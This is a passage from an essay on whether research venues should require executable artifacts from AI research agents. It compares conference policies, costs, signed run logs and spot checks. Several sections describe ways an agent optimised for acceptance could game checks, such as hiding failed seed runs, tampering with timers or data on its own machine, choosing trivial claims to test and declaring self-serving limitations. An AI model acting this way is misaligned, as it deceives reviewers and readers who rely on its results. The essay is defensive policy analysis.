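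The best countermeasure is for the checker to draw new seeds after the agent has submitted its code, so that the agent can't have selected for them. Several new runs cost several times as much as one, though, and the checker may not be able to afford any for an expensive experiment. A complete log of the agent's runs is cheaper and would show the 19 that failed. NIST suggests using AI tools to pick out suspicious transcripts for people to read, and found that its own system worked better when it had the intended solution to each task. Research claims rarely come with a known solution, so reviewers of an agent's logs would have less to compare them with. They would also need a log that the agent could not edit.

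#### Which claims the evidence covers

Conferences let authors choose which claims an evaluator tests. A human author may leave out an important result for an innocent reason, such as the experiment taking a month. But an agent optimised for acceptance could learn to list five trivial claims with perfect evidence and leave its main conclusion unsupported.

The obvious solution is to let the checker choose which claims to test. A simple rule would be to test every number in the report's abstract and a random sample of the rest. The agent then has to package evidence for all its claims, since it doesn't know which ones the checker will pick. But the checker has to understand the work well enough to see which results matter, and packaging everything takes more effort, though fairly little for an agent. An agent could also write vaguer claims, like the ones that ARATest's developers could not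 interpret.

An author can also say that the full experiment would take too long to repeat and supply a small version. OOPSLA accepts this because it is often true. But the author then chooses which part the checker sees, and can pick one where the method does well. It would be better if the author supplied the full code and the checker picked cases at random. The checker can also time a few cases to see whether the estimated running time of the whole experiment is believable. The checker still can't see an effect that appears only at full scale from a random sample.

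Artifacts that run only on the authors' machines are the hardest to check. Whoever controls the computer can replace the timer, the standard programs or the stored data, much as the agents did in the virtual display task. Checkers could require a research agent's experiments to run on rented hardware that the checkers set up themselves, which would work for most ordinary GPU experiments. If the equipment is unique, a remote run is better than nothing, but it is closer to a demonstration than an independent test.

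Premise 6 is false if the checker only runs the author's package in the author's harness, since every type of gaming described here could go undetected. It is much more plausible if the checker controls the machine and the measurement, chooses some of the claims and inputs after submission, and reads the code. Even then, a determined agent could sometimes game the check, so the artifact should stay public for others to attack later.

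## What form a requirement could take

Executable evidence may often be useful, but that alone does not justify requiring it. A conference or laboratory could instead invite agents to submit artifacts and let readers give more weight to the claims that have them. If packaging an artifact takes an agent almost no effort, readers could treat a missing one as a warning sign, which might make a rule unnecessary.

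A voluntary scheme works only if readers know why an artifact is missing. The data might be private, the author might not have bothered, or the result might be false. A requirement makes the author give a reason. It also covers the authors least likely to volunteer, those who expect to fail. But it costs more to run than a voluntary scheme and will sometimes exclude good work, so the details matter a lot.

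### Rules that venues have tried

Most conferences let authors choose whether to enter artifact evaluation after acceptance. SC, the supercomputing conference, also requires every submission to describe its artifact. *Artifact Evaluations as Authors and Reviewers* (Guilloteau, Poquet and colleagues, 2024) reports that SC's forms made authors state important information, and that the 2024 committee could screen out obviously incomplete artifacts before scoring any, although some incomplete ones still got through. A description is quick to read, but it is prose, and a research agent could describe an artifact as inaccurately as it describes an experiment.

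Guilloteau and colleagues also object that a failed artifact gets no second chance, because the accepted paper will always point to the archived version. They ask whether an independent body could evaluate artifacts before authors submit their papers. This would suit research agents, which can package an experiment as soon as they finish it, but the body would need to limit how often an agent can resubmit after seeing the result.

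SPIN, a conference on software verification, requires artifacts for full tool papers and makes them optional for other papers, according to *Artifact Evaluation*, its 2026 instructions for reviewers. The main claim of a tool paper is usually that the software works, so evaluators can learn little without the software. Evaluators first test whether the artifact installs and runs, and authors have three days to respond and fix any problems. Evaluators then try to reproduce the paper's data without contacting the authors. This order would also work well for agents, because they could repair the packaging but could not keep adjusting the analysis until the numbers matched.

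In SIGOPS's *Lessons from Five Years of Artifact Evaluation at EuroSys*, the chairs of the conference's evaluations propose making evaluation compulsory for all accepted papers and, in the long term, making acceptance depend on the outcome, especially for research based on a tool. Each paper's reviewers would tell evaluators which results to verify. Authors could opt out in special cases, such as papers from industry or work with commercial potential. That exemption would be much too broad for research agents, because companies such as Sakana AI build some of them.

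CHES, the cryptographic hardware conference, dropped its Reproduced badge in 2025 without giving a public reason. One guess, from neuromancer.sk, is that equipment was the problem, since evaluators would struggle to rebuild an author's laboratory in the time available. Participants in a workshop discussion that De Viti and colleagues describe similarly complained that evaluation is designed for software and often marks research on custom hardware as not reproducible. Losing the badge does not seem to have deterred authors, since the conference statistics page *CHES* lists 30 artifacts in 2024 and 31 in 2025.

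### What the USENIX Security mandate changed

USENIX Security has the best-documented compulsory rule, although sources disagree about when it began. According to neuromancer.sk, it began in 2026, but USENIX (2024), which runs the conference, had already announced it in a preliminary call for the 2025 edition. The final call for 2025 said that authors were "expected to openly share their research artifacts by default" or explain in detail why they could not. The wording was mild, but USENIX would rescind the acceptance of any paper that claimed to have artifacts and failed the availability check.

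USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) is stricter and requires authors to share artifacts when they submit a paper, so reviewers can use them in deciding whether to accept it. Reviewers also judge any reason given for not sharing. If they reject the reason, the authors must supply the artifact or the paper will not be published, according to USENIX's call for artifacts. In both years, authors could choose whether to have anyone test that the code worked or reproduced the results.

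The conference's statistics page, *USENIX Security*, shows what happened when the rule began in 2025. The percentages in the table are calculated from the page's counts.

| Year | Artifacts | Functional | Reproduced | Reproduced, as a share of all artifacts | Reproduced, as a share of Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 140 | 119 | 96 | 69% | 81% |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% | 79% |
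| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% | 74% |

The conference had 252 more artifacts than the year before but only 51 more Reproduced badges. The number of badges rose by about half, but the share of artifacts that earned one fell by almost half.

The 38% is not a success rate, because the page doesn't show how many of the authors counted in 2025 applied for the Reproduced badge. Before 2025, nearly everyone in the count had volunteered, and most wanted more than the Available badge. The 2025 count also included authors who submitted only because they had to. The ratio of Reproduced to Functional badges changed much less, which suggests that the code that evaluators tested was about as good as before.

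The mandate may not have caused all 51 extra badges either. NDSS, another security conference, kept its evaluation voluntary, and its Reproduced badges rose from 45 in 2025 to 70 in 2026, a slightly larger percentage increase than at USENIX Security. But USENIX Security's number had grown by only three the year before the mandate, so the mandate probably made some difference.

Two broader studies seem to disagree about what such rules achieve. *Systems vs. Security*, ReproDB's comparison of evaluation results across 15 conferences, calls mandates "the strongest lever" and finds that participation more than doubled in a single year. *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) searched almost 9,000 security papers for links to artifacts. It found that recent policy changes coincided with a clear move to stable hosting services, but not consistently with more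 sharing.

Both findings could be right, because ReproDB counts artifacts that go through evaluation, while Vansteenhuyse and colleagues count links in papers. Many authors may already have been putting their code on GitHub without submitting it for evaluation. USENIX Security's Available badge no longer accepts GitHub, so the mandate would have moved their code to a permanent archive and into ReproDB's count without increasing the number of authors who shared code.

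An availability rule therefore mainly makes artifacts available, which would still be worth requiring of research agents. A check for missing files could have caught most of the AutoSOTA repositories that auditors could not verify, without running any code, but it would have missed the repositories that reproduced their numbers despite a fault.

### Rules that already apply to AI authors

Agents4Science, held in October 2025, was the first conference to require an AI system as the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes two compulsory checklists, one on methods and ethics and one on how much of the work AI had done. It mentions no requirement to submit code. The organisers rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the rest, human experts reviewed the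 79 with the highest scores, and the conference accepted 48.

The organisers used a program to search the web for every reference in the 253 complete submissions, a check that did not depend on authors volunteering anything. The program flagged at least one reference as doubtful in about 56% of the submissions. Some flags may have been mistakes, but the exercise shows that a venue can check one kind of factual claim in every paper at little cost.

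Venues that publish research about agents have not gone much further. Artifact evaluation was optional at the 2026 ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems, according to ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation*. The section on AI use in USENIX's 2026 call includes requests for integrity and respect for reviewers' time, but no separate standard of evidence.

A reproduction project for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, came closer to an artifact standard for agents. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* requires coding agents to start a logbook from a fixed template, give each claim its own page, record their work as they go, and validate the logbook before publishing it. Over 19 days, 1,221 people used agents to produce 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

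Automated judges counted 266 papers as fully reproduced, but for 242 papers different teams got conflicting results. Dong and colleagues mention one case in which the organisers withdrew a finding against a paper because the agent had compared running times in different units. So an agent's claim that someone else's work fails to reproduce also needs checking, and a reader can start with the logbook.

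Some developers, including ScientistOne's, build a similar requirement into the agent itself. This is useful quality control, but the developer decides what counts as passing and can change it at any time.

### The choices in a rule

A rule for research agents has to specify which claims it covers, what form the evidence takes, who runs it, how much they may spend, what happens after a failure, and who is exempt. Dong and colleagues' system at the STAI-X 2026 conference shows that the spending limit, the consequences of failure, and the exemptions depend closely on one another. Authors had to resolve every issue that the AI checker raised and a human reviewer approved, or the conference would leave their accepted paper out of the proceedings.

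The checker had only 30 minutes for each table or figure. It could not fully reproduce 68 of the 133 results with the time and resources it had, and those 68 came from 27 of the 36 papers. If the conference had required full reproduction within those limits, it could have excluded three-quarters of its papers because they needed more time or resources to check.

Authors declared in advance what a checker could rerun and what might prevent a rerun. For each failed check, a second agent then decided whether the authors should fix the problem. Only 17 of the 85 failed checks led to a request. Three more requests concerned code that did run, bringing the total to 20 issues in ten papers. All ten teams updated their code. The reviewers eventually closed every issue, though in six cases the agent had confirmed only that the missing code was now there.

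The arrangement depends on honest declarations. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of those ten papers, the agent asked for changes in 58% of its assessments when it had the authors' completed checklists and in 72% when the checklists were blank. Some of that gap is appropriate, because a good explanation should settle some complaints. But a research agent optimised for acceptance could learn to declare whatever limitations draw the fewest questions. It is safer to have reviewers decide whether an excuse is good enough, as USENIX does.

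The table applies the six choices to three kinds of claim. It is one reasonable version, and a venue with more money or less tolerance for error could choose differently.

| | A benchmark gain | A result from one very expensive training run | A conceptual argument about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | The headline numbers and the description of the method | The model's scores and the main facts about its training | The facts, figures and theorems the argument uses |
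| Evidence | Code, data, environment and a complete log of runs | The trained model, saved stages of training and a signed log | Sources, search methods, and any code or proofs |
| Who checks | Programs, with people reviewing flags and a sample | Programs for the scores, specialists for the training | Programs for the references, people for the reasoning |
| Budget | A few times the cost of the final experiment | A small fraction of the cost of training | A few hours of expert reading |
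| After a failure | Repair if the test was blocked, reject if the result contradicts the claim | The same for scores; label the rest unverified | Correct the facts and reconsider the argument |
| Exemption | Rarely needed | No full rerun | No executable test of the conclusion |

#### A benchmark gain

Claims that are inexpensive to rerun are the easiest case, and the rule for them can be strict. If an agent claims a gain on an experiment that takes four GPU-hours, five fresh runs with seeds chosen by the checker would cost $60 at $3 per GPU-hour. The checker should use the benchmark's official evaluation program where there is one. The checker should also read the code, because a claim like the IHDP one could pass a rerun but would fail that check.

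The report also attributes the gain to propensity features. That explanation needs its own evidence, such as a run without those features. If the agent never did that run, it can still report the gain, but it should present the explanation as a guess.

#### One very expensive training run

Suppose an agent spends $10 million training a model once and reports that a new training method made the model better at mathematics. Nobody will pay for a second run just to check. But if the agent supplies the trained model, a checker can verify its scores for a tiny fraction of that cost. If the model is too dangerous or valuable to publish, the checker could have private access, much as USENIX lets authors restrict access to sensitive artifacts.

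The training itself is harder to verify. According to Dong and colleagues, the machine-learning systems conference MLSys let its checking agent review training logs for some papers in 2026 instead of repeating the training. But an author can edit an ordinary log. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) propose a record that would reveal any later edit. While the experiment runs, a separate program records digital fingerprints of the code, settings and printed output, along with the reported scores and hardware usage. An independent service then signs the record with a key the author doesn't have, so the signature no longer matches if anyone changes even one character.

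Keita and Homan's system, K-Veritas, also registers runs that fail or stop early, so an author can't quietly discard them. They acknowledge that it misses runs made without the recording program and that a tampered operating system could give it false readings. A signed record is thus much more convincing if the agent doesn't control the machine. The record also shows only that a computation produced the number, not whether the test data leaked.

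A checker could add spot checks. Suppose the agent saves the state of training at 1,000 evenly spaced points, and the checker repeats five randomly chosen segments between them, for about $50,000. If 10% of the segments were false and repeating a false segment always exposed it, the chance of catching at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Small differences between GPUs would make the comparison less certain. Even a perfect record of this run would not show whether the new method caused the improvement, because that requires a comparison with the old method. Smaller runs of both methods could help, but they need to represent the full-scale result, as Guilloteau and colleagues note of reduced experiments in general. The agent should report the scores as checked and the cause of the improvement as a hypothesis.

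#### A conceptual argument about safety

An agent might argue that monitoring a model's written reasoning will stop being a good safeguard once models can solve hard problems without writing anything down. A checker can't verify that conclusion by running code, but the argument may rest partly on results it can test, such as measurements of how well current models do without written reasoning.

USENIX Security's mandate already covers reviews such as *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), which examines research on AI and cyber threat intelligence. The paper meets the policy by providing a list of the 123 papers it covers, the exact search queries that found them, and the questionnaire and combined answers from a survey of 18 practitioners. A reader can use these materials to repeat the search and check whether the review left out inconvenient work, but they don't establish that its interpretation is right.

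An agent's argument could come with the same kind of package. A program would check that the references exist, and a person or a model would check that they support the claims the agent cites them for. If a cited measurement turned out to be wrong, the agent would have to correct it and say whether the conclusion still holds. The argument should not carry a badge like the one for a reproduced experiment, because readers might think someone had verified the conclusion.

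### Should agents face a stricter standard than people?

Agents produce far more claims than people do, package evidence with less effort, and have no reputation to lose. The difference in effort is a strong argument for holding agents to a stricter rule than people, even if agents are no less honest. A rule that adds several months of work to each paper a student writes may do more harm than good, while an agent might meet the same rule with an hour of computing.

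The case for equal treatment starts from the fact that a number without evidence is unsupported whoever writes it. Keita and Homan would require signed records from all authors. They print two tables of believable accuracy scores, ask readers to pick the real one, and then reveal that both are invented.

A separate standard would also need to define what counts as an agent's paper. At Agents4Science, where AI was supposed to lead, authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in only 23.3% of submissions. In 56.7%, AI did more than half at every stage. The remaining papers were more mixed, and people often did more of the early planning. Any threshold would treat very similar papers differently. Authors could also avoid a stricter rule by understating what the AI did, and Bianchi and colleagues write that researchers already often hide their use of AI.

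A conference can deal with most of the differences between agents and people without mentioning agents in its rule. USENIX limits every author to seven submissions per cycle, a limit the paper-writing system FARS would reach in about 18 hours. A conference could also check more of the claims from anyone who submits many papers. Punishing an agent makes little sense, but if authors break a promise to share artifacts, USENIX can bar them from submitting to future conferences. The person who submits an agent's paper therefore has a reputation at stake.

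Public venues should probably use one standard of evidence for everyone and vary how often they check. But a laboratory that runs its own agents has good reason to demand more evidence from them than from its staff, at least until the agents have a long record of accurate reports. The laboratory knows which reports the agents wrote, can record everything they do, and may act on their findings without outside review.

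### Would a strict rule skew research?

If agents get credit only for claims that a checker can run, they may avoid questions that don't lead to such claims. Suppose an easy question takes five hours of computing and a hard one takes 50, and a paper on either has a 60% chance of acceptance. For every 50 hours, an agent could expect six accepted papers on easy questions or 0.6 on hard ones, a ratio of ten to one. If the requirement cut the chance for hard questions to 20%, because their evidence is difficult to check, the ratio would rise to 30 to one.

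The example also shows that much of the bias would exist without the rule. Bianchi and colleagues describe no artifact requirement at Agents4Science, yet 64.3% of the complete submissions were about AI and machine learning, compared with 15 papers in mathematics and 10 in physics. Some of that imbalance must come from who heard about the conference, but machine learning is also the field where agents can most easily run an experiment from start to finish.

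Vansteenhuyse and colleagues found that sharing varies substantially between areas of security research, so a uniform rule would burden some areas more than others. It is unclear whether existing mandates have changed what people study, and neither their summary nor ReproDB's covers this. A venue could find out by comparing the subjects of its submissions before and after it introduced a rule.

If experiments had to pass a strict check but essays on harder questions were exempt, an agent optimised for acceptance might write essays instead, or rephrase a weak experimental finding as a conceptual argument. Venues would then receive more of the claims that take people longest to evaluate. Requiring evidence for the factual parts of every argument would reduce this incentive but not remove it.

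Requiring executable evidence may steer research toward questions whose answers are easy to check, and this risk is greatest when the agent chooses its own questions. In AI safety, many important questions are about systems that do not exist yet, so a program that counted only reproduced results would neglect them. The people in charge can reduce this neglect by deciding how much effort each question gets before they know which answers will be easy to check. They can then apply the artifact standard to the evidence for each answer, without using the number of claims that pass to measure how much useful research the agent has done.
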